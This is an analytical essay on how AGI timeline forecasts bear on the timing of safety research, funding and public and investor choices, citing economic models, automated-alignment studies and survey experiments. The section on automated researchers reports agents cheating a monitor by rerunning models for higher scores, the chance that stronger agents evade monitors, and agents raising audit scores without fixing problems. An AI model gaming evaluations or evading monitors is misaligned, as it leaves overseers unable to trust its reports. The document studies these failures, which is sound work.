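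Cotton-Barratt built a second model in which work done today attracts more work later, as Ord's recruitment does. The value of extra work then depends on how much people have already done on each problem, because an extra unit adds a larger percentage to a smaller total. The median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much work as the earlier one. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, so work on the later scenario came out about 1.5 times as valuable. He designed the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them.

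Most of the medians come from five people's guesses. Multiplying the lowest guesses in the first model gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt accepted that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the conclusion. His more general argument, which doesn't depend on the estimates, is that a low probability of early AGI isn't enough to justify ignoring it, because the low probability may also be why nobody else is preparing.

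His soon scenario ran until 2035, and many current forecasts put AGI before then. If the soon scenario is more than a third as likely as the later one, and the other medians stay the same, the second model also favours soon work. Those medians have probably changed, though, because far more people now work on AI safety than in 2015.

Cotton-Barratt also considered what would happen if the early date passed without AGI. He wrote that people hate looking silly, and that it is hard to ask someone to spend twenty years on work that will probably look wasted afterwards. If a large research effort made it seem certain that AI would come soon, and it then didn't arrive, getting attention for later risks could be harder. He thought researchers could guard against this, presumably by being open about the odds.

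### How fast a funder should spend

A funder can defer safety work by leaving money invested. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all the money that the effective altruism movement had set aside for AI risk. Each year the funder can buy safety research, buy influence over the companies building AI, or save. Savings earn a return. Research and influence accumulate, but in the main case research loses about 3% of its value each year and influence about 25%. Research loses value because the methods for building AI may change, which is a version of Ord's nearsightedness.

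Research and influence together determine how prepared the funder is when AGI arrives. As preparedness increases, the probability of a good outcome rises along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. For each year, the model multiplies the probability of a good outcome if AGI arrives that year by the chance that it does. It adds up these results and searches for the spending plan with the highest total.

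The best spending rates varied widely. The table gives approximate averages for 2022 to 2030, as a share of the funder's capital each year.

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median AGI date 2030 | Median AGI date 2040 | Median AGI date 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

An earlier expected date for AGI always means faster spending, but the date has a much larger effect when the problem is hard. If the problem is hard and AGI is expected in 2030, the funder should spend as much as possible before it arrives, whereas if AGI is expected in 2050, the funder does better to save until it can afford enough research to reach the steep part of the curve.

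Cook and Corlouer put actual spending at no more than 3% a year, lower than any figure in the table. Longer timelines alone therefore can't explain the low spending, at least within the range they considered. Funders may have disagreed with the model about something else, or may not have been setting budgets this way. Cook and Corlouer also mention the possibility that funders had too few good projects and too few people to vet them.

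Spending too slowly also did more harm when AGI was expected sooner. For a problem of medium difficulty and a median AGI date of 2030, the best plan did 39% better than steady spending of 4% a year, but for a hard problem and a 2050 median, it did less than 2% better. A funder who is confident that AGI is far away loses little by getting the schedule wrong.

The model can include a "fire alarm", a period just before AGI when the funder knows it is coming. Including one unexpectedly raised the best rate of spending before the alarm, even though a warning might seem to be a reason to save money for the last months. The warning was still very valuable. If the funder could spend 10% of its money in a final six months, its score was 36% higher than with no warning.

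These percentages are only as reliable as the model's roughly forty inputs, and Cook wrote that he had spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". The model also barely accounts for AI help with research, which is now probably the strongest reason to wait. A funder who expects AI to make research much cheaper near the end can only approximate this, for example by raising the returns to spending during the fire alarm.

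Another weakness is that the model uses a general discount rate of 2% a year for things going wrong, but a funder who waits also takes the risk that its particular donors won't have the money later. The estimate of the movement's wealth, $32.3 billion, included $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Cook and Corlouer published on 24 October 2022, and FTX filed for bankruptcy less than three weeks later.

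### Dividing a laboratory's computing power

Inside an AI company, safety researchers compete for chips with the people building stronger models and with paying customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models this competition from the arrival of an Automated Coder to the arrival of AI that outperforms top experts. In the model, a regulator divides compute among capability research (x), safety research (s) and customers (i), with shares that sum to 1. The regulator tries to minimize the probability of catastrophe, defined as a permanent loss of human control over AI. It must keep customers' losses within a budget and delay no capability by more than twelve months.

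Capability, F, runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. It grows at the rate

pace = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

K is the company's total compute, which doubles every six months. φ(F) is the current model's productivity at AI research, which rises tenfold over the period. In the baseline, ε is one half, so halving the research share cuts the pace to about 71% of what it was. Because the stock of chips keeps growing, the halving delays the end of the period by only 4.1 months.

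Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S. In the baseline it grows each month by

σ × [½ + ½ × √(s ÷ 0.05)]

Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute and might come, for example, from studying models already in use. The other half has diminishing returns to compute, so doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning overall by only about a fifth.

The two quantities meet in the equation for danger:

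hazard per month = [h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(−S)

The first term, h(F), is "state risk", the danger from each month spent with models of a given capability. The second contains k(F), the "step risk" from each gain in capability when a stronger model is trained, regardless of how long the training takes. Going slower adds months of state risk and doesn't directly change step risk, but it also gives safety knowledge more time to grow, which reduces both risks by the same proportion. In the baseline, σ is about 0.086, so if a company consistently devotes 5% of its compute to safety, the danger halves roughly every eight months relative to what it would otherwise face.

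The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the hazard summed over the whole period. Gan's baseline gives 50% of compute to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. The period lasts 18 months and has a 75% probability of ending in catastrophe. Gan takes both figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and sets σ using the same example's judgement that a strict safety regime would cut the risk to 40%. The 75% and 40% figures are judgements, because nobody has measured these risks.

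Early safety work does better in this model because knowledge reduces the danger that comes after it. A discovery that halves all later danger would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 50% if made at the start of the period. If made halfway up the capability scale, when a quarter of the total hazard has already passed, it would cut the probability only to about 58%.

Another reason to do safety work early, unrelated to danger, is that customers would lose more if the same share of the company's compute were taken from them later. Each percentage point becomes more useful to them as the number of chips grows and the models improve. Discounting the future at 3% a year favors waiting, but the effect is much too small to matter here.

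Gan allows customers to lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the period, or about two months' worth. If the company spreads this loss evenly, it can raise safety's share of compute from 5% to 14.8%, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%. If it concentrates the same loss early, the probability falls to 51%. Under the early plan, safety starts with more than a third of all compute and returns to 5% halfway up the capability scale. Capability research keeps its 50% throughout, so the extra safety work doesn't delay any capability.

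Gan repeats the calculation with a starting probability of 25%, and the early plan cuts it to 14%. In both cases the plan removes a little under half of the total hazard, and the results differ because the assumed starting probabilities differ, so the second result isn't independent support for the first. Someone who thinks the starting risk is 2% can accept the algebra and still expect a much smaller benefit.

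The extra safety compute could come from capability research instead of customers. This slows progress and gives safety knowledge more time, but it also delays the end of capability research, when customers can use the chips it frees. In the baseline, Gan finds that customers are the cheaper source if they can use more than 63.5% of the company's compute once capability research ends. Below that share, some of the safety compute should come from capability research too. The result is sensitive to how much compute goes to research at the start. Anthropic's accounts show that most of its compute does not serve paying customers, which suggests taking the safety compute from research.

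Gan shows that the best ratio of safety compute to customer compute falls over time, which favors doing safety work early, unless better tools make safety research much more productive. Its productivity would have to rise more than 3.16-fold over the period, and even that might not be enough. A 3.16-fold rise, the square root of the assumed tenfold improvement in model quality, would only offset the growing value of better models to customers. Productivity would also have to outpace the growth in compute and make up for the shrinking amount of danger left to prevent. This threshold plays a similar role to m, but it is higher than the simple sum would suggest for an 18-month wait, even at a 20% yearly chance of AGI.

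Some of the assumptions favour early work. In the baseline, safety knowledge never goes out of date and applies fully to stronger models, which removes Ord's main reason for waiting. Learning depends on safety's share of compute, not the amount, so a company gains nothing by waiting until it has more chips. Gan also considers other assumptions, but the numerical tests in which knowledge transfers poorly to stronger models keep safety's share of compute constant, so they don't test the timing of safety work.

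The period also begins when an Automated Coder already exists and safety knowledge is at zero. The model therefore supports doing safety work early in the final 18 months, but it doesn't directly cover whether a company in 2026 should wait for the Automated Coder. A company could do very little safety work until the Automated Coder arrives, put a third of its compute into safety that day, and still follow the early plan exactly. The argument that safety knowledge protects everything that comes after it would be a reason not to wait, provided that the knowledge lasts.

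### How a date selects the research

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind say they are highly uncertain about when powerful AI will arrive, but find it plausible that it will be developed by 2030. They therefore want an "anytime" approach, which the company could put in place quickly if it had to. So they concentrate on safeguards that fit easily into the way companies already train and run models, such as better oversight during training and monitoring afterwards.

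The assumption also counts against some kinds of research. Shah and colleagues doubt that certain approaches would be ready in time, though these might provide stronger theoretical guarantees. Ten years earlier, Cotton-Barratt wrote that if AI might come soon, researchers may do better to assume a particular kind of AI and solve the problem for that case than to look for a general solution.

A plausible early date was enough to produce this effect. Shah and colleagues give no median and don't claim that AGI by 2030 is likely. A forecaster could move their median from 2032 to 2040 without changing the DeepMind plan, as long as 2030 stayed plausible. Safety planning may therefore depend on the early tail of a forecast, whereas public arguments about timelines are mostly about the middle.

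The same paper also defers work on new risks from superintelligence, and covers AI that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Shah and colleagues justify this with a second forecast. They expect capabilities to improve without large jumps as compute and research effort grow, so they can prepare for the next few steps and leave the rest for later. But they also think AI might speed up its own development, in which case the next few steps could take very little time. They say AI may then have to do more of the safety work.

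This is good evidence of how the team justified its choices, but weaker evidence that the expected date of AGI caused them. DeepMind builds and sells models using current methods, so it would have reasons to study safeguards for them even if it expected AGI in 2060. A plan from the same team that assumed a late date would be a useful comparison, but none is public.

### Can AI do the safety research later?

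Today, the case for delaying safety work depends heavily on AI being able to help with it. OpenAI's 2023 Superalignment pledge also relied on the hope that AI systems could eventually do much of the work of aligning their successors. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examined whether models could speed up alignment research as they were already speeding up model development. The AI agents in the study worked on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and Anthropic reported that they outperformed human researchers on this one problem.

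A larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), followed in August 2026. It covered ten kinds of bad behaviour that researchers can already measure, including deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each one, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on a small open model. Each test trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and the agents could continue for up to 48 hours. They could not copy answers from a stronger model, and a separate monitor checked their code before each test.

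The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, according to Anthropic's summary. They also improved scores on tests that the agents had never seen and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 human safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose methods, and together they covered seven of the ten behaviours. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

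The comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans could not improve their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best score came from roughly 150 attempts. On deception, the agents' best method closed 85% of the gap, and the human proposals closed 20% on average. But according to Anthropic, the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

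A final experiment came closer to what a company would need if it deferred its safety work. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 fix an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, using about 2,400 training examples, the repaired model scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is an impressive result for such a small effort, but the two models were very close in ability, at 156 and 158 on a general capability index, so it may not carry over to aligning a system far stronger than the model doing the research.

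The study suggests that m is large for failures that are easy to measure. Eight hours of human work in 2024 might look like poor value next to what agents can do for a few dollars in 2026. But this also weakens the argument for waiting any longer, because AI can now help with this kind of work. A company that put it off until AI could do it should now be doing it.

Deferral is riskiest for the harder failures, which the study doesn't test. An agent needs a score to improve, and some failures have no benchmark because they are rare or have only just appeared in the strongest models. Others may show up only after an AI has worked on a task for days, so each experiment would take days too. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. In Gan's terms, φ would grow quickly while σ lagged, which is when waiting does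 worst.

Even the measured results have gaps. The study rejected methods that damaged a model's general abilities, but its check could miss any drop smaller than roughly 11 to 13 points. The models became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by as much as twelve points, and still passed. The monitor also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent reran the same model hoping for a higher score, and none of the methods the study reported came from the cheating. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so agents that tried harder might evade the monitor more often.

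The audits may be the larger problem. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models and admitted that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment that severe. If an audit can miss serious problems, an automated researcher can raise the audit score without fixing them. Better agents won't solve this by themselves, because they will only get better at raising whatever score people choose as the target.

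This suggests deferring some safety work and starting other parts now. Chen and colleagues propose that humans choose or build the tests, agents search for methods that pass them, and humans refine the results. If the work is divided this way, a company could reasonably leave much of the search for training methods to later models, but it would need to start building the tests well before then. A test for a failure that appears only over several days of work could take a long time to get right.

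## Surveys and experiments on whether forecasts change choices

Researchers can test whether a forecast date changes people's choices by randomly assigning people to read different dates and comparing what they do. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in income, politics and everything else, so if people who read "2030" choose differently from people who read "2060", the date is very probably the reason.

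### Telling the public that AI is near

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran an experiment on 2,440 American adults, published in *The Journal of Politics* as *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Three groups read a short text in which experts predicted that "transformative AI" could replace workers in many jobs, from software engineers to nurses. The predicted year was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. A control group read no timeline. Participants then estimated when automation would reach their own jobs and other people's, rated their worry about losing work, and gave their views on policies such as a universal basic income, limits on automation and funding for retraining.

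Earlier dates generally didn't make respondents more worried or more supportive of these policies. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three groups and compared them with the control group, they found that reading any of the texts increased concern about technological unemployment but didn't change policy preferences.

Of the three texts taken separately, only the 2060 one significantly raised worry about job loss, according to the university's press release, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (UC Merced, 2025). The researchers suggested that 2060 might have seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. But in a 2023 survey reported in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), American adults expected the first AGI in two years and the first human-level AI in five. The two terms mean nearly the same thing, so these answers are hard to take literally, but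 they don't suggest that the public finds early dates absurd. The 2060 result could also be due to chance, because Menon and Zhang compared three dates on several outcomes.

The experiment was large enough to detect moderate effects but not small ones. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 610 people, and a comparison of two groups would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 standard deviations. A difference of that size would put about 56% of one group above the other group's average.

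A bigger limitation is that the texts did not meaningfully change when people expected job losses to happen. A forecast can affect a choice only if people believe it at least a little, so roughly

effect of the text = years by which it moves the expected date × effect of each year on the choice

Suppose that reading "2030" moves someone's expected date for AGI from 2045 to 2043, and that each year nearer raises their support for retraining by 0.02 standard deviations. The text would then raise support by 0.04 standard deviations, which this experiment would almost certainly not detect. But if someone came to expect AGI fifteen years sooner, their support would rise by 0.3 standard deviations. Menon and Zhang's result is therefore good evidence that a paragraph with a date in it has little influence on the American public, but much weaker evidence about an executive who has changed their mind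 after months of studying forecasts.

The American public influences AI companies mostly as customers and voters, not by ordering chips, so the experiment is more relevant to whether forecasts of early AGI create demand for regulation than to whether they attract investment.

### Changing the message instead of the date

The date in a forecast may matter less than what people expect to happen then. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of different messages about AI risk on 1,063 people. Messages about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. This might explain why forecasts of superintelligence fail to move many people, but it doesn't explain Menon and Zhang's result, because their texts were about jobs.

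Information can reassure people about automation, even if an early forecast date does little to alarm them. In *The End of Work Feels Near*, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave randomly chosen Americans and Germans scientific information about automation's likely effects on work, and their concerns fell. The response depended on what people had believed beforehand.

Researchers in Munich and Vienna found that seeing AI as a job killer makes people less satisfied with democracy and less likely to join debates about future technology (AlphaGalileo, *Perceiving AI as a ‘job killer’ negatively influences attitudes toward democracy*). If this is right, a frightening forecast could make people more anxious but less likely to demand new rules.

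Climate researchers have also struggled to make a distant risk feel close. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), 1,654 parents read either a factual climate report or a letter from an imagined future person, who in one version was the parent's own child. Compared with the report, neither letter had a statistically significant effect on support for climate policies or willingness to donate.

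Public officials have more direct power over AI than most voters, but there is even less experimental evidence about them. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 local officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. A prompt about the year 2100, randomly assigned to some officials, had no significant effect on their views of AI. This only loosely resembles an experiment on timelines, because the officials were not told that AGI would arrive earlier or later.

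### Managers who decide whether to use AI

The largest effect in any of these experiments was among people who make decisions about AI at work. In November 2025, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues randomly assigned 1,995 American and British managers to watch one of three videos of about two minutes each (*Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, 2026). One video summarized research on how AI raises productivity, another covered research on how it displaces workers, and the control video gave neutral facts about AI companies.

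The video about displaced workers reduced managers' intentions to adopt AI or argue for it by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two in three managers who watched it had weaker intentions than the control group's average. Managers who watched the video also planned to employ fewer people, by about 0.2 standard deviations, so a preference for employees over AI doesn't fully explain their reluctance to adopt it.

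AI companies' revenue forecasts depend partly on AI being able to do work that people now do. Evidence that AI can do this work made these potential customers less keen to buy it. A forecast that AI will soon replace office workers might therefore attract investors but discourage some of the managers whose spending is supposed to repay those investors.

The productivity video had no significant average effect, and the results rule out one larger than 0.2 standard deviations. Merritt and colleagues think this is because most managers already had favourable views of AI. Managers whose teams rarely used AI became more willing to argue for it after the video, by about 0.2 standard deviations. If investors are similar, another optimistic forecast should have little effect on those who have followed AI for years, and more on those who are new to it.

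But the videos contained research findings instead of dates, and the managers answered questions soon after watching them. Some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, and others may have forgotten the video within a week. About 70% had said beforehand that they expected their team's use of AI to grow over the next year. The experiment didn't track purchases, and a manager who becomes less enthusiastic may still renew the same software contract.

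### What investors say and what they hold

There appears to be no published experiment that gives investors different AGI timelines, but other financial experiments show how one could work. In *Beliefs About the Stock Market and Investment Choices* (2026), researchers surveyed customers of an online bank and told half of them that, historically, one period's stock market return had barely helped predict the next. They then tracked the customers' trades through the bank's records. Among people who had expected the market to bounce back after falls, those who received this information bought significantly less equity during the Covid crash months later.

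A similar experiment on AGI would need to separate what investors believe from what they think other investors believe. Gorodnichenko and Yin (2024), in *Higher-Order Beliefs and Risky Asset Holdings*, found that the two kinds of belief about stock returns are correlated but distinct. An investor who hopes to resell AI shares might not react to being told that an early AGI forecast is wrong, but might sell if told that nobody else believes it.

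The best regular evidence on professional investors is Bank of America's monthly survey of fund managers. The November 2026 survey, held from the 6th to the 12th, covered 169 managers with $461 billion in assets. The share who thought companies were overinvesting in AI exceeded the share who thought they were underinvesting by a record 38 percentage points, according to Mint's *AI boom euphoria fades*. Of those surveyed, 52% expected at least one of the largest AI data centre operators to announce a capex cut within six months.

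February's survey of 162 managers with $440 billion in assets had also set a record. Futurism's *Blinking New Warning Sign Appears for AI Industry* put the share at 35%, but described the question as about capex in general and didn't make clear whether the figure was net. The three-point rise between the two surveys is weak evidence of a real change.

The same managers also report whether they are "overweight" in technology, meaning that they hold more of it than their benchmark does. In February, the net share who were overweight fell from 19% to 5%, according to the Greek news site Liberal.gr. By October it had risen to 37%. Fund managers as a group moved heavily into technology shares in the months after a record share of them complained about corporate spending, so the complaint was a poor predictor of their own investments.

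In November the net share dropped to 12%, the steepest monthly fall since June 2006. The drop fits poorly with a simple version of the claim that shorter timelines attract investment. METR had published its findings on Anthropic the day before the survey opened, and the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier while the survey was running. But chip shares had been falling since early October, and many fund managers may not have read or believed the new forecasts.

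None of the questions in these press reports is about when AGI will arrive, and a manager's view on overinvestment doesn't show when they expect it. Someone could expect AGI in 2028 and still think companies are overinvesting, because competition will pass most of the gains to customers and leave the companies that built it with poor returns. In August, nearly two-thirds of investors said they needed clearer evidence that AI makes money before they bought more AI shares, according to Mint's *Investors ditch semiconductor bets as AI bubble fears rise*. Their answer concerns revenue, which is the main alternative to AGI forecasts as an explanation for AI investment.

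### Do early dates lead people into safety work?

Many people who work on AI safety expect AGI soon, but they could easily have formed that expectation after choosing the work. A student may worry about AI for other reasons, take a job in safety, and then adopt their new colleagues' timelines.

A survey could find a strong link between short timelines and safety work even if nobody chose a job because of a date. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 AI researchers, 30% expect AGI within ten years. From the whole group, 140 go into safety because they are worried about AI. Their worry is unrelated to dates, so 30% of them, or 42, expect AGI within ten years. Over the next few years, their colleagues persuade half of the other 98 to expect it too. Now 91 of the 140, or 65%, expect AGI within ten years, compared with 30% of everyone else.

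Departures from the field can strengthen the link between expecting AGI soon and working on safety. If safety researchers who come to expect AGI later tend to move to other fields, a survey of current safety researchers will miss them. Someone who gave up a good career because of AI risk also has a motive to keep believing that the risk is near. And a single event can cause both worry about AI and a forecast of early AGI, as when a researcher tries a new model and is alarmed by how good it is.

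Surveys of event audiences have the same problem. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on people who attended a Harvard event in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 who completed surveys both before and after, the median estimate afterwards was a 70% probability that unimpeded AI development would lead to human extinction or severe disempowerment. Of these respondents, 96% agreed that reducing this risk should be a global priority. But people who choose to attend such an event are hardly typical, and there was no comparison group of people who did not attend.

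Surveys of AI researchers usually cover when AGI will arrive and how risky it is, but they don't seem to cover what respondents would work on if they expected AGI ten years later. Putting that question to safety researchers and funders would help a little, though people are often poor judges of why they chose their jobs. It would be better to record their AGI forecasts before they choose a job and again afterwards, which would at least show whether the forecast or the job changed first.

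An experiment could test whether forecasts change what people do. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, an experiment registered for June 2026, measures whether participants opt in to improving their skills, which is closer to an action than rating a policy is. A career adviser could run a similar experiment with people considering safety work, randomly assigning half to read the AI Futures Project's forecast and half to read the later dates from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Both are genuine forecasts, so the adviser wouldn't have to deceive anyone. A year later, the adviser would check whether the two groups had taken different jobs.

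## Studies of how companies use AGI forecasts to persuade

Some researchers study the forecasts that company leaders publish, or interview people who have to make promises to get funding. Close reading can show how a writer builds a claim, whom they address and what they leave out. Interviews add the reasons people give for their promises. Neither method can show that a promise affected funding, since readers may have ignored it or already made up their minds.

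### Two essays by company leaders

In the autumn of 2024, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic each published an essay about the future on a personal website. Sam Altman's "The Intelligence Age", from 23 September, has about 1,000 words and few qualifications. Dario Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace", from October, is about ten times as long and hedges a great deal. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compared them using critical discourse analysis, a method of reading that looks at how a writer's wording and omissions make some people seem entitled to authority. The two essays share four rhetorical operations:

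- Self-exemption: the writer disowns the role of prophet and then takes it up. Amodei complains about AI leaders who talk like prophets, then predicts cures for most diseases and a doubled human lifespan.
- Teleological naturalization: the writer presents AGI as the next stage of history instead of the result of choices by companies and investors. Altman puts an "Intelligence Age" after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages.
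- Qualified acknowledgment: the writer admits a risk without letting it change the conclusion. Altman raises the loss of jobs, then points out that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter.
- Implicit indispensability: the writer describes a future that people can reach only through companies like his, but doesn't mention revenue, investors or competitors. Anthropic's name appears only twice in Amodei's essay.

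Both essays use the same four operations, even though OpenAI and Anthropic compete and have different attitudes to risk. Barkett therefore concludes that the essays reflect the companies' position, and not just the personalities of the two men. Two essays are weak evidence for this, and the study has no comparison essay by someone outside an AI company. The head of a fusion start-up or an enthusiastic professor might well write in the same way. Barkett accepts that imitation and shared market pressures could explain some of the similarity.

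The charge of self-exemption is also hard to answer, because a writer's modesty counts as further evidence of ambition. Barkett reasonably asks whether a disclaimer narrows the claims that follow it, and finds that Amodei's opening disclaimers don't. Amodei's later discussion of limits does better. He lists five things that could hold back even a very intelligent AI, including slow experiments and scarce data, then guesses that AI could speed up biology at least tenfold, and possibly much more. Barkett thinks these figures only make the vision feel calculated, but the limits may have lowered Amodei's main guess.

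Barkett describes the two essays as attempts to build a sociotechnical imaginary. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, who study the politics of science, use this term for a shared vision of a desirable future, attainable through science and technology, that institutions support and promote in public. They developed it to explain national projects such as South Korea's nuclear power programme. The essays seem better described as vanguard visions, which are futures promoted by a small group that is close to the technology and claims the authority to define what is possible and desirable. An imaginary has to be shared, and Barkett has no evidence about what readers thought.

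Neither essay contains a date that its author could clearly miss. Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, which could mean March 2030 if counted as two thousand days from publication, or June 2038 if counted as five thousand. Amodei thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. The essays would have been very little help to an investor deciding whether to buy chips for 2028.

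OpenAI closed a $6.6 billion funding round nine days after Altman's essay appeared. The timing is less suspicious than it might look, because newspapers had been reporting talks about the round since August, so most of the investors had probably decided before they could read the essay. Barkett considers the simple explanation that talk of inevitability supports a company's valuation, while talk of helping humanity lowers the risk of regulation, but calls it incomplete because such essays also help create the authority their authors rely on. Both explanations predict the same wording, so reading the essays more closely won't show which is right.

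### Promises that nobody can check yet

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) uses public statements by AGI leaders to develop a theory of "deep hype", in which vague dates are central. Ordinary hype surrounds a product for a short time and often ends in disappointment. Deep hype is long-term overpromising about the transformation of civilisation. Its promises are nearly impossible to check in the present because they involve many uncertainties that stretch into an undefined future.

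Belsunces Gonçalves identifies nine kinds of uncertainty. Four are about the technology: what AGI means (conceptual), what people would use it for (application), when it will arrive (temporal) and how it would make money (value). The other five are about its effects: governance, economic, geopolitical, existential and ethical.

A promoter can adjust its claims more easily when several things are uncertain at once. If the date passes, the company may still be able to claim success under a loose definition, and if one use disappoints, it can talk about another. Belsunces Gonçalves contrasts this with insulin, whose purpose is so narrow that its makers could not easily recover from a failure. This adds to Beckert's "fictional expectations" a reason why investors might stay committed after a disappointment.

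The theory fits some AGI claims better than others, because some set a date instead of referring to an undefined future. OpenAI's goal, for instance, has a deadline of March 2028. In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50%, and whether AGI arrives by then will soon be clear.

The paper's least supported claim is that shifting company timelines often reflect funding cycles. Belsunces Gonçalves doesn't compare the two. A researcher could do so fairly easily by listing every date that each company leader has given, along with the company's funding rounds, and checking whether the dates tend to move earlier just before a round. Legg's forecasts would not fit the claim well, because he was still giving the same estimate in 2023, after DeepMind had gone from a start-up to a part of Google.

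The paper's main example of investment following the promise of AGI is the round of up to $40 billion that OpenAI announced in the spring of 2025, with AGI research as a stated purpose. But ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users by then, and an investor could have bought shares for that reason alone. The paper also misdates an open letter that called for a pause in training the largest models. It places the letter six days after a Senate hearing held in May 2023, but the letter came out in March of that year. The error matters more here than it would in most papers because the paper is about how public statements set off attention and investment.

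### What researchers say about their own promises

Interviews can give more direct evidence about a funding decision than public essays can. For the University of Edinburgh doctoral thesis *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, Galanos (2023) studied documents from earlier periods of AI hype, roughly 1960 to 1975 and 1980 to 1990, and interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain, mostly academics, between 2017 and 2019. The analysis of promises uses 14 of the interviews.

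By the end of the 2010s, people who didn't build AI were making grand promises about it more often than people who did. Specialists tended to play down their work. One who used machine learning in marine robotics said that, stripped of its appealing name, the technology was an algorithm trying to optimise something. Another complained that people in almost every industry expected AI to solve their problems and were nearly betting on it.

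But the specialists also made promises they doubted. A robotics researcher told Galanos about a psychologist who wanted to use a desktop robot with autistic children in schools. Colleagues warned him not to promise speech recognition, because it didn't yet work on children's voices. The university's internal reviewers, who were social scientists, would not let the proposal through unless he promised it. A construction engineer said reviewers would reject a proposal for "traditional machine learning" because it wasn't AI.

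The pressure varied by funder. One language researcher said reviewers for Britain's engineering research council would object if applicants oversold their work, whereas the European Research Council wanted proposals so visionary that she had never won its funding. The robotics researcher said British funders had once assessed final reports but no longer had the staff to do so. In terms of van Lente's promise-requirement cycle, researchers won funding by making a promise, but nobody enforced the requirement that followed from it.

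These accounts are fairly credible because the researchers were admitting something unflattering. They also concern actual applications, which makes them better evidence about funding than anything in Altman's or Amodei's essay. One interviewee had tried to sell investors an AI-run fund in 2007 and 2008 and found it very hard. A decade later, he thought almost anyone with AI in their business plan could get funding, though he admitted this was an overstatement.

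Galanos acknowledges that the thesis lacks the views of venture capitalists and private industry. The British academics were promising in grant applications that a robot would understand children, rather than that AGI would arrive in 2028. The interviews also predate ChatGPT. The interviews show that sincere people exaggerate when funders reward it. This makes it more plausible that company leaders do too, but they answer to different funders and have much more at stake.

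### Does the need for money make company dates too early?

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". Its example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who has dismissed the climate costs of data centres on the grounds that people won't coordinate to solve climate change, so AI offers a better chance. AI Now argues that keeping AGI always on the horizon also keeps money flowing into the computing infrastructure that the largest companies need. Many people draw a further conclusion about the dates themselves. Their argument has four steps:

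1. AI companies need a great deal of outside money to build their next models.
2. Investors provide more of it when they expect AGI soon.
3. Company leaders therefore give earlier dates than the evidence supports.
4. Everyone else should therefore expect AGI later than company leaders say.

Few people would dispute that the companies need money, but a critic can't assume that investors respond to AGI dates, which is much less certain. The argument still works if company leaders only believe that investors respond, since that belief would be enough to tempt them to use AGI dates to attract investment.

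AI company leaders can sincerely believe their AGI dates and still give dates that are too early. Someone who expects AGI in three years is more likely to found an AI company, and is probably more convincing when raising money for it, so the people who end up in charge tend to expect AGI early. Commercial pressure can also favor later dates, because missing a date is embarrassing. Altman has also played down AGI, saying that the world will mostly go on in the same way after it arrives.

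A company leader's need for money can make their AGI prediction very weak evidence, but it gives an investor no reason to think AGI is less likely than before. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 30% chance of AGI within five years, then hears a company leader predict it. If a leader with nothing to gain would make that prediction 90% of the time when AGI is that close and 20% of the time when it isn't, the investor should raise their estimate to about 66%. If a leader who needs money would make it 95% of the time when AGI is that close and 80% of the time when it isn't, the investor should raise their estimate only to about 34%.

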